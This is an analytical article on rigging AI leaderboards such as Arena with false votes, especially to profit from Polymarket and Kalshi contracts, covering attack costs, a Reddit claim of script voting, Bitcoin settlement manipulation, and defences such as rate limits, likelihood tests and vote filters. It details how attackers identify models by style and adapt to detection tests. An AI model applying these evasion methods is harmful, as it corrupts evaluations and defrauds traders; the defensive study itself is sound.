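| Polymarket, best model on Arena | Noon Eastern time on a set date | The best rank | Higher unrounded score, then alphabetical order |
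| Kalshi, top model on Arena | 10 a.m. Eastern time on a set date | The best rank | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Kalshi, number one on any day | 10 a.m. every day until a set date | A company with sole first place on any one day | Nobody wins that day |
| Kalshi, coding on LiveBench | 10 a.m. Eastern time on a set date | The highest coding average | Backers of the tied companies split the payout |

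Kalshi's Arena contracts use a rank in which models share a place unless one is ahead by more than the margins of error. The model with the highest score can't be clearly behind any other, so it always has at least a share of first place, and it then wins the tie-break on score. A lead of a fraction of a point therefore pays as much as a lead of 50 points, even though a careful reader would treat the smaller lead as a tie.

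The any-day contract is stricter in one way, because a shared first place doesn't count. The leader has to be clearly ahead, which took about 13 times as many changed votes in tests by Oyarhoseini and colleagues. But a company needs to lead on only one morning, so it gets a new chance every day.

Under its terms, Kalshi also disregards any revision that a ranking's owner makes after the contract expires. If Arena found false votes a week later and removed them, the bet would stand. Kalshi can review an outcome before it pays, but otherwise it settles the contract by the following day, which leaves little time for anyone to notice a problem.

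Visitors' votes play no part in LiveBench's coding average, so a crowd can't vote to change that contract's outcome. The outcome depends on which models the site has scored by 10 a.m. on 31 December 2026. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Traders were offering almost 60 cents for the Anthropic contract, while a panel of eight forecasters put Anthropic at 35% and OpenAI slightly higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series had no model under its Codex coding brand, and seven of the eight forecasters named this gap as the factor most likely to change the market before the end of the year. If a company without a contract comes first, all nine existing contracts pay nothing. This is plausible, since Abacus.AI had no contract and was in fifth place with 82.47 points.

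### What a manipulator could win

By 15 June 2026, Polymarket's market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of that month had a volume of $15.01 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026). The open interest, the value of contracts that traders still held, was $819,000. Open interest is a better guide to what a manipulator could gain, because volume counts a contract again every time it changes hands, and nobody can win more than the other traders stand to lose.

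Volume can also mislead because much of it may be in contracts on companies that lose. Accrue's *which company has best ai model end of november* records a total volume of $7.5 million for the November 2025 market. About $2.7 million of that was in contracts on the French company Mistral, and those contracts ended up worthless. Only $833,000 was in contracts on Google, which won.

Markets on single models are far smaller. One for 17 April 2026 reached $67,000, according to Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*, and the one for 20 June had drawn $8,000 from 105 traders when Polymarket Explorer recorded it. These small markets are probably easier to rig, because two versions of the same model can compete in them with almost equal scores. Polymarket's own example of a tie is between Claude Opus 4.6 and its "thinking" version. If those two swapped places, a market on companies would not be affected,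 because both belong to the same company.

On the other side of the comparison is the cost of the votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* breaks it down as follows:

total cost = accounts × price of an account + actions × price of an action + cost of learning to recognise the model

The last item is the $440 already mentioned, and without defences the other two are close to zero. But if the site rejected prompts it had seen before, the attacker would have to learn to recognise the model's answer to every new prompt, at about $2.20 each. In the simulation, Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 45,000 interactions to move from second place to first, which would then cost about $99,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 206,000 to move from fifth to first, which would cost about $453,000.

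| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated attack cost with no defences | $440 |
| Volume of the market for 20 June 2026 | $8,000 |
| Volume of the market for 17 April 2026 | $67,000 |
| Estimated cost of 45,000 interactions if every prompt must be new | $99,000 |
| Open interest in the end-of-June company market | $819,000 |

On an undefended leaderboard, even the smallest of these markets could have covered the cost of the attack. With the stricter rule, only the company market could, and probably not easily, because a manipulator would have to buy a large share of the contracts on one side, which raises their price and attracts attention. Kalshi also sets a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per member for each option in its two contracts that settle on a set date. On futures exchanges, such a level is normally the point at which the exchange may ask a trader to explain a position, not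 a fixed limit.

The bets that pay the most are also the hardest to rig. In November 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of having the top model at the end of the month, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model*. A $1,000 bet against Google at that price would have returned about $36,000 if it won. But a rival would have had to pass all three of the Google models near the top of Arena's text board.

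Trading on inside knowledge is a much simpler way to make money from these markets than rigging votes. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports that Meta's chance of having October's best model rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched Muse Wonder. Anyone who knew the launch date could have more than doubled their money, even though Meta remained unlikely to win. Robinhood, a brokerage that resells contracts from Kalshi and other exchanges, bars the ranking owner's employees and anyone with important non-public information from trading these contracts (*Best AI this week*, 2026). Somebody who had secretly arranged a thousand votes would arguably hold such information too, though the rule seems to be meant for insiders.

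### The claim on Reddit

Only one detailed public claim of rank-fixing seems to exist, and nobody has confirmed it. In early 2025, a Reddit user described voting on Arena with a script and betting on the result. The post has since disappeared, so its content is known only from the comments under it. One commenter put the profit at $10,000, and another at $15,000 from two markets.

Profits of that size were at least possible. A bet of about $1,500 on ChatGPT at 13 cents, its price in early January 2025, would have made $10,000 if it won. Making the same profit on Gemini at 83 cents would have taken a bet of about $49,000. Which kind of bet the author made matters a great deal, because a winning bet on the favourite shows very little if the favourite would probably have won anyway.

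The votes are harder to believe. If the author had needed as many interactions as the simulated attacker who moved Gemini up one place, the script would have had to send more than 3,000 prompts a day for two weeks. Overtaking a nearly tied model would have taken fewer, but any such script would have stood out because most visitors vote only a handful of times.

Arena answered that it had protections against such attacks. Commenters quoted Arena as saying that a Python script wouldn't be enough, that an attacker might not notice the site filtering out their votes, and that it would release a test in which the attack failed. One commenter said the post came down at Arena's request.

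The writer Gwern Branwen was unconvinced, pointing out that Arena never said it had blocked this particular attack, although the author had given enough detail to find it in the records. In Branwen's experience, an organisation that responds to a reported breach by listing its defences and asking for the report's removal has usually been breached.

 

A weak denial doesn't show that the attack worked, though. The author may have cast votes that Arena discarded, and won the bets by luck or good judgement. Arena does not seem to have published the test it promised, which would have helped to show whether the attack worked.

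The post's author also suspected companies, particularly Google, of doing the same. An account in the name of Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, replied that Google "100%" did not, because doing so would defeat the purpose of the site.

In January 2025, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* included a note from Arena that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the board. It isn't clear whether Arena wrote this before or after the Reddit post. The note is also limited evidence, because Arena is least likely to know about well-disguised votes. Later in 2025, Arena wrote in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* that any sizeable gain in score has to come from a substantially better model. But that dispute was about private tests before a release, so the remark is weak evidence about false votes. No confirmed case of a vote campaign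 changing Arena's leader seems to have emerged since.

### Bitcoin bets that settle every five minutes

A different kind of bet provides much better evidence. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A trader who holds the contract can try to push the price to the winning side by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the window closes.

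Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, examined 16,073 of these contracts from the first two months. Once trading in them began, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, rose by about half in the last ten seconds of each window. The increase was nearly four times as large when the outcome was still open, which is when pushing the price is most likely to pay. Some of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds, as expected if the late orders weren't based on new information.

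The researchers took the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 of them, and classed them as manipulated. In ordinary windows, a side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. When a push ran against it, it lost 34% of the time. In the manipulated windows, 821 of about 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million, and small traders lost $7.6 million. (Heid (2026), in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, gave a figure of $1.28 million in July. The larger figures come from the paper's November version.)

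These figures probably overstate how much was deliberate. Windows with heavy one-sided late trading would contain more upsets than usual even if everyone were honest. Only about a quarter of the price movement reversed in the closest contests. The researchers also identified the manipulators by their profits, not their orders.

Comparing contracts with different rules gives more convincing evidence. Dai and colleagues propose two changes to the contract, and Polymarket's own contracts can be used to test each one.

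The first is a longer window. In their model, buy and sell orders arrive one at a time, and a manipulator's final orders matter only if the earlier ones have nearly cancelled out. Suppose each order has a 60% chance of going in the direction of Bitcoin's true value. The chance of an exact balance is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and 1% after a hundred, so the manipulator seldom gets an opportunity in a long window. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract fits this prediction. Late trading rose by only about 7% when the contract settled, and the price showed no detectable reversal.

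The second is to settle on an average price. From 14 August 2026, Polymarket used the average over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds moves the result only a sixth as much. After the change, the remaining pushes against the favourite succeeded no more often than chance movements did in ordinary windows. The researchers had identified 921 accounts that made $7.4 million from manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change. In the 79 days after it, those accounts made $8,000. The researchers had chosen the accounts for their earlier winnings, which would explain some of the decline but probably not all of it.

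When a bet depends on a single moment and traders can cheaply change the outcome, some apparently do. Arena's leaderboard is harder to change at a chosen moment because updates appear days apart and a vote has no effect until the next one.

Averaging would also help less on Arena than with Bitcoin. Someone propping up the price of Bitcoin has to keep buying to hold it there, while a false vote keeps counting without further effort. If Polymarket settled on a model's average score over a week, a manipulator could vote before the week began. The delay would still give Arena and other traders more time to notice the false votes.

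US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Whether a bet on Arena's rankings meets that standard depends largely on how well Arena screens its votes, which the exchange doesn't control.

### Launches and investors

Companies also benefit from a high rank at one moment. When Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it said the model had debuted at number one on Arena's leaderboard by a significant margin. An announcement like this stays online after other models have moved ahead, much as a writer is still called a "bestselling author" after the book drops off the list.

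But a company needs a burst less than a bettor does, because it chooses its own launch date, whereas the bettor must be right on a date set by the exchange. The company can also wait for the result of Arena's private tests and mention its rank only if the rank is good. If it comes third, it can advertise its price or coding scores instead.

Investors may be harder to impress with a brief lead, because raising money usually takes weeks or months and they can check the current board at any time. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being judged on the site's scores, but did not trace any particular deal to a rank.

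A company also has more to lose than a bettor with an anonymous account, who risks little beyond the stake. Arena publicly criticised Meta over the customised version of Llama 4, even though that case involved no false votes.

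## Which detection and rate-limiting measures work on AI leaderboards?

Rate limits and logins make a burst of votes harder to cast, but they do little against a campaign spread over a month. Tests for unusual voters work better against the slow campaign because they need several votes from the same account to detect anything. In simulations, even the better tests lost much of their power once the attacker knew about them.

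### What each defence makes more expensive

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* calculates the cost of an attack by adding the cost of the accounts, the cost of the actions and the cost of learning to recognise the model, which is at most $440. A site can raise any of these costs, for instance by lowering the number of actions each account may take. The number of accounts an attacker needs is the total number of actions divided by that limit, rounded up.

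| Defence | What it raises |
|---|---|
| Rate limits | The number of accounts |
| Tests for unusual voters | The number of accounts, since each can cast fewer false votes |
| Logins | The price of an account |
| CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated programs | The price of an action |
| Rejecting repeated prompts | The price of an action |
| Dropping conversations that reveal a model's name | The cost of recognising the model |

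Even the $440 is partly the result of a defence. When Huang and colleagues asked models who they were, the answers revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time. Arena already discarded votes from conversations that mentioned a model's name, so an attacker had to learn to recognise models by their style instead. In July 2025, Arena strengthened this filter by using an AI model to detect conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering. Arena drops these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes.

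### Rate limits and logins

Suppose a site limits each account to 50 interactions a day, a figure invented for this example. The table applies that limit to the simulated attacks in which Gemini 1.5 Pro reached first place after 45,000 interactions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 206,000.

| Length of the campaign | Accounts for 45,000 interactions | Accounts for 206,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 900 | 4,120 |
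| 1 week | 129 | 589 |
| 30 days | 30 | 138 |
| 90 days | 10 | 46 |

A limit like this would seriously hinder campaigns on Amazon, but on a pooled leaderboard it mainly blocks rushed campaigns, which few supporters have any reason to run. Someone who has bet on the leaderboard has more reason to rush, but can still start weeks before the bet is settled unless it depends on a newly released model.

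A much lower limit would help more. Huang and colleagues suggest basing it on ordinary visitors' usage, such as the median. Visitors in their data averaged only about 3.5 votes each. With a limit of four interactions a day, an attacker would need 375 accounts to make the 45,000 interactions over a month, or 11,250 accounts to make them in one day. But a limit at the median would restrict the more active half of honest visitors, who supply most of the votes.

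The limit has to apply to prompts as well as votes. The simulated attacker who sent 45,000 prompts cast only about 3,000 votes, including mistaken ones. If the site allowed each account 50 votes a day and unlimited prompts, about 60 accounts could complete the attack in a day.

Requiring logins raises the price of each account, because the attacker needs a separate email address, phone number or social media profile for each one. The study doesn't estimate that price. If each account cost $1, the accounts for a one-day burst would cost $900 and those for a month-long campaign $30. For the month-long campaign to cost $99,000, the figure for the stricter rule on prompts in the previous section, each account would have to cost $3,300. Logins are therefore useful mainly because they let a site look at all of one person's votes together.

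Huang and colleagues point out that these measures may also change how visitors use the site, because they would no longer be anonymous. The ranking would then reflect a different set of prompts and preferences.

Arena (2026) limits how much a visitor can use each model and how often a visitor can run chats overall. Visitors can't pay to remove these limits, and the help page describing them gives no figures. According to another help page (Arena, 2026), visitors can create an account with Google or a non-temporary email address, and account holders get higher limits. That page lists the image and video boards among the features that require an account, but not text battles. If visitors can vote in text battles without logging in, Arena presumably has to apply its limits to a browser or an internet address, which is probably easier to replace than an account.

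### CAPTCHAs and repeated prompts

Requiring a CAPTCHA for every vote or prompt adds a small cost to each one for an attacker, because automated solving services charge by the puzzle. At a hypothetical price of one cent, 45,000 puzzles would cost $450, about as much as learning to recognise the model. Honest visitors would have to solve the puzzles too, and people who come to cast three or four votes may not bother.

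Rejecting repeated prompts looks far more effective in theory. Learning to recognise a model's answers to 200 prompts cost $440. An attacker using only those prompts would have to send each one about 225 times to reach 45,000 interactions. If every prompt had to be new, each would cost about $2.20.

That price assumes that for each prompt, the attacker collects 50 answers of 512 tokens from each of 30 models. The ten private models cost $1.28 per prompt at $5 per million tokens, and the 20 open models cost 92 cents at $1.80 per million.

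AI has become much cheaper since then. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, nearly two years would cut the cost per interaction from $2.20 to between one and two cents, and the cost of 45,000 interactions from $99,000 to less than $1,000.

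But the estimate probably doesn't apply here, because it is for a buyer who can switch to a newer, cheaper model that does equally well. An attacker has to collect answers from the models on the board, and their prices per token have not obviously fallen. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus cost $1.95 per million output tokens in June 2026, slightly more than Huang and colleagues assumed for open models. Providers may also charge for the long reasoning that newer models do before they answer. So $2.20 may still be roughly right for 30 current models, or even too low.

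A bigger problem is that the attacker may not have to pay the $2.20 at all. That figure applies only if learning to recognise the answers to one prompt doesn't help with the next. Min and colleagues trained a single classifier to identify which model wrote an answer, then tried it on new prompts. It picked the right one of 25 models about 79% of the time. In a small check on answers from three models on Arena, it was right for 93% of answers to prompts from its training and 89% of answers to new ones. These were small or cheap models from 2024, and today's leading models may be harder to tell apart. Still, if one round of training covers most new prompts, each further prompt costs almost nothing, and banning repeated prompts adds little to the $440.

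Arena uses a milder version of this defence. Since July 2025, it has limited how many votes it keeps for the most repeated 0.5% of prompts. This removes about 10% of all votes, most of them presumably honest, since many people try the same greetings and test questions. A prompt that someone sent 225 times would probably be among the most repeated, though Arena doesn't say how many repeats put a prompt in that group.

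### Tests for unusual voters

A site can also look for accounts whose votes don't resemble those of other visitors. Huang and colleagues propose a likelihood test. For each of a user's votes, the site works out how likely an ordinary visitor would have been to cast it, using past votes. It multiplies these probabilities to get *L*, the likelihood of the user's whole record, and then calculates

*T* = −2 ln *L*

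*T* is higher when a user's votes are less likely. The site simulates many ordinary visitors who cast the same number of votes, and treats the user as suspicious if fewer than 1% of them have a *T* at least as high.

If a model normally wins 30% of its battles, a user who votes for it three times out of three passes, because about 2.7% of ordinary visitors would do the same. A user who votes for it four times out of four fails, because only 0.8% of ordinary visitors would do that.

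The attack on Gemini's rank took 696 useful votes. Over a month with 30 accounts, that is about 23 votes per account, far more than four. In a one-day burst with 900 accounts, it is less than one vote per account, which is too few for the test to work. To stay at three votes per account, an attacker would need 232 accounts however long the campaign lasted. So even a simple test can force a slow campaign to use many more accounts than the rate limit alone would.

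(At the 1% threshold, up to 1% of honest users would fail by chance, or nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 in the study's data. That is acceptable if the site quietly ignores their votes, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.)

The test is weaker near the top of the board, where rank matters most. If a model normally wins 60% of its battles, a vote for it is always the more likely outcome, so a user who always votes for it gets a lower *T* than a typical honest visitor. Someone promoting a model from second place to first would therefore pass the test, while someone promoting a weak model would soon fail it.

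In Huang and colleagues' experiment, an attacker always favoured one model and voted at random in other battles. The test detected the attacker from the random votes, but it no longer worked when the attacker used the public ranking to vote more plausibly in those battles.

One proposed defense is for the site to add random noise to each rating before publishing it and keep the true ratings private. Honest visitors vote on the answers they read, so their votes follow the true ratings, while the votes of an attacker imitating them follow the published ones. The site can then test which set of ratings better explains a user's votes.

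Adding more noise to the published scores makes imitators easier to detect but makes the ranking less accurate. Suppose one model is truly 10 points ahead of another, but the site publishes it as 10 points behind. Honest visitors would choose the better model 51.4% of the time, while an imitator who follows the published scores would choose it 48.6% of the time. It would take well over a thousand votes to tell an imitator from an honest visitor. If the true lead were 100 points and the site published it as a deficit of 100, a few dozen votes would be enough, but errors that large would make the ranking unusable.

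Adding noise to the ratings also fits badly with Arena's promise that anyone can check its results. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to share all the votes behind the public board from July 2025, and an attacker could use that data to calculate the true ratings. The current policy promises only a fraction of the data. Noise could also decide bets on the leaderboard, because the leading models are often only a few points apart. Arena's changelog doesn't mention altering its ratings.

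Arena has had its own method for identifying anomalous users for years. LMSYS (2024), the research group that helped start the site, wrote that the method was public, and Chiang and colleagues described it in a 2024 paper on the site. According to Min and colleagues, it too looks for voting that departs from the normal pattern.

### How the defences did against simulated attacks

Min and colleagues tested three defences on past Arena votes. The simplest ignored a user's next 200 votes after they gave the same response in 100 battles in a row. Skipping a battle counted as a response, so the rule caught an attacker who votes only when the target model appears and skips every other battle. It removed 80% of that attacker's gain. Hardly any honest visitors would notice the rule, since so few take part in 100 battles.

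The result is encouraging, but it covers only the least careful attacker. An attacker who varies the votes avoids the rule. A burst from 900 accounts with 50 interactions each would also avoid it, because no account would reach 100 interactions.

Huang and colleagues' likelihood test detected random voting and one of the two more advanced attacks, both of which use every battle to help the target. When the attacker adapted that advanced attack to the test, the detection rate fell to about 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. The other advanced attack was hard to detect even without adaptation.

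The third defence filters individual votes instead of users, so it doesn't matter how many accounts the attacker has. The site uses past ratings to predict the winner of each battle and discards any vote against a strong favourite.

| The site drops upsets when the favourite's chance was above | Places gained by voting only in the model's own battles | Places gained by voting in every battle |
|---|---|---|
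| 90% | 5 | 10 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 |

Even the strictest filter left the stronger attack with more than half of its gain, and it also harms the ranking. A favourite with a 75% chance of winning should lose 25 of 100 battles, but if the site drops those 25 votes, its record will show no losses. A 70% chance corresponds to a lead of about 147 points, so the filter would remove every honest upset across a larger gap. This would hold back a model that deserved to rise, which seems too much harm for such a modest defence.

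None of these tests can stop someone with enough money. Huang and colleagues concede that an attacker could hire many people who vote honestly most of the time, and that a site can only make this more expensive.

### Changes to the ranking and the site

A site can also reduce the effect of false votes without identifying them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes, which is probably the simplest useful defence. Without it, 100 forced wins could add about 190 points to a model with only 100 honest votes, compared with about 32 points for a model with 1,000. The minimum delays honest companies only briefly.

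Other changes mainly make the ratings more accurate. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to battles in more common pairings, so that models with many votes don't dominate the fit. A vote's age still doesn't affect its weight. The change may help attackers slightly, because a false vote now counts for more in a rare pairing than in a common one. The main simulations used votes from before this change, so an attack today could need a somewhat different number of votes.

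The weighting also widened the margins of error, and therefore produced more ties. Arena now shows these ties separately from the rank. Each model has a "raw rank", which is simply its place in order of score, and a "rank spread", which Arena defines as follows:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

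Suppose four models score 1,512, 1,503, 1,500 and 1,493, each with a margin of 4 points either way. The model with 1,500 ranks third by score, but with a range of 1,496 to 1,504, it could be anywhere from second to fourth. Its best possible rank is second because only the top model's lower limit, 1,508, is above 1,504. Its worst is fourth because the other three models all have upper limits above 1,496.

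The stricter test by Oyarhoseini and colleagues showed that rank spreads are much harder to manipulate than raw ranks. On five of their seven sets of results, they couldn't put one model clearly above its neighbour, even when they added up to 5% more votes and chose both the pairings and the winners. On two sets of Arena text votes, though, 26 and 32 well-chosen votes were enough to do this at one place in the middle of the ranking. They suggest that a site could delay updates or collect more votes when a few comparisons have that much influence.

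But the rank spread protects only people who look at it. Headlines and company announcements will probably quote the raw rank, which takes the fewest votes to change.

Fleisig and colleagues propose a more fundamental change, to the ranking rule itself. A Bradley–Terry fit behaves much like the Borda count, an election rule under which, with 55 candidates, a voter's first choice earns 54 points, the second 53, and so on down to zero. Someone can exploit this by nominating extra candidates who tend to beat a rival. Under a harmonic version of the rule, first place earns 1 point, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3, so places far down the list hardly matter. Kiribati has used the ordinary rule for some elections and Nauru the harmonic one, and tactical voting and nomination seem to have worked less well in Nauru.

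To adapt this to AI models, they first rank the models by their head-to-head results and then weight the wins of the model at rank *r* by

weight = (1 − *β*) + *β* ÷ *r*

With *β* at 0.75, the researchers' preferred setting, a win by the top model counts fully, a win by the second counts 0.625 and a win by the tenth 0.325. The most a company could gain by planting ten copies of another model fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The new weights also change the ranking when nobody is cheating, and the researchers haven't yet tested them against false votes. They also suggest a rule against submitting many similar models at once, which would be easier to explain.

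One suggested defense against people who flood a board with prompts that suit one model is to group the prompts, for instance by language, and give each group equal weight. Thousands of extra Hungarian prompts would then not change how much Hungarian counts. But a language with 20 battles would have as much influence as one with 50,000, so each vote in the smaller group would count 2,500 times as much. Fixing each group's weight at its usual share of traffic would avoid this.

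They also think sites should stop visitors from viewing many comparisons without voting, since an attacker waiting for one model to appear has to skip nearly every other comparison. In Min and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who skipped the other comparisons gained 5 places, while one who called them all ties gained 2 and one who voted at random gained 3. But an attacker who voted as ordinary visitors do also gained 5, so the rule would probably stop only careless attackers.

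### What Arena used in late 2026

Arena's record of changes, which covers the period since July 2025, lists several that affect false votes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and for attempts to learn a model's name |
| 23 July 2025 | New weights for battles, which widened the margins of error |
| 17 September 2025 | A filter that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns |
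| 13 January 2026 | More consistent use of the filters, and removal of duplicate votes on the text-to-image and video boards |
| 10 March 2026 | Only the person who wrote the prompt can vote on the video boards |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from some ordinary chats count towards the boards |

The entries up to 26 October 2026 show no later change to how Arena filters votes. Its main defences appear to be these filters, the rate limits, the accounts and the minimum of 1,000 votes. Before 2025, it also had a bot filter from the internet company Cloudflare, and in January 2025 it was adding a CAPTCHA. It is unclear whether it still uses either.

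Arena says the September 2025 filter targets people who vote arbitrarily rather than on the quality of the answers, which could include bored visitors as well as partisans of one model. Arena doesn't say which test the filter uses or how many votes it removes, so outsiders can't judge how well it would catch a careful campaign. Keeping the details private makes sense, given how much the simulated attackers gained from knowing the test.

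The January 2026 clean-up changed the rankings only slightly, which suggests that the votes it newly removed hadn't favoured particular models by much. False votes that passed the filters could still have affected the rankings.

The change in May 2026 may be one of the more useful measures, though Arena presents it as a way to collect more votes. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen ones. These chats require an account, and users can't choose when a battle occurs. An attacker relying on them would need about ten chats per battle, or about 450,000 chats for 45,000 battles. Attackers can still use the ordinary battles, but the extra votes dilute any false ones.

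### The timing of votes

Timing should be the easiest way to spot a burst of false votes, but none of the four studies of vote manipulation seems to have tested this method, and it doesn't appear in Arena's record of changes. Researchers have used timing elsewhere, for example to find fake stars on GitHub and bought downloads in app stores.

Looking for sudden spikes might work better on Arena than on app stores or bestseller lists. An app or a book can legitimately become popular overnight because people choose what to download or buy, but Arena's visitors can't choose which models they see in a battle. If a newspaper praises a model, more people may visit the site, but the model's share of the battles should stay the same unless Arena shows it more often. A sudden rise in one model's share of the votes would therefore be hard to explain innocently.

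A rough calculation suggests that a one-day burst of votes would be easier to detect than the same votes spread over a month. Arena's text board collected about 9.2 million votes in its first three and a half years, or around 7,000 a day on average. If 100 models were in rotation, each would appear in about 140 votes a day. An attacker who added 696 votes for one model in a single day would raise its daily total to nearly six times the usual number. Spread over 30 days, the same votes would add about 23 a day, or 16%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation.

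Arena could run such a check on its own records, since it knows which models it showed and presumably when each vote came in. The check would help most against someone trying to win a bet with a last-minute burst of votes from hundreds of accounts, each with too few votes for a likelihood test. It would probably miss a campaign that lasted a month.
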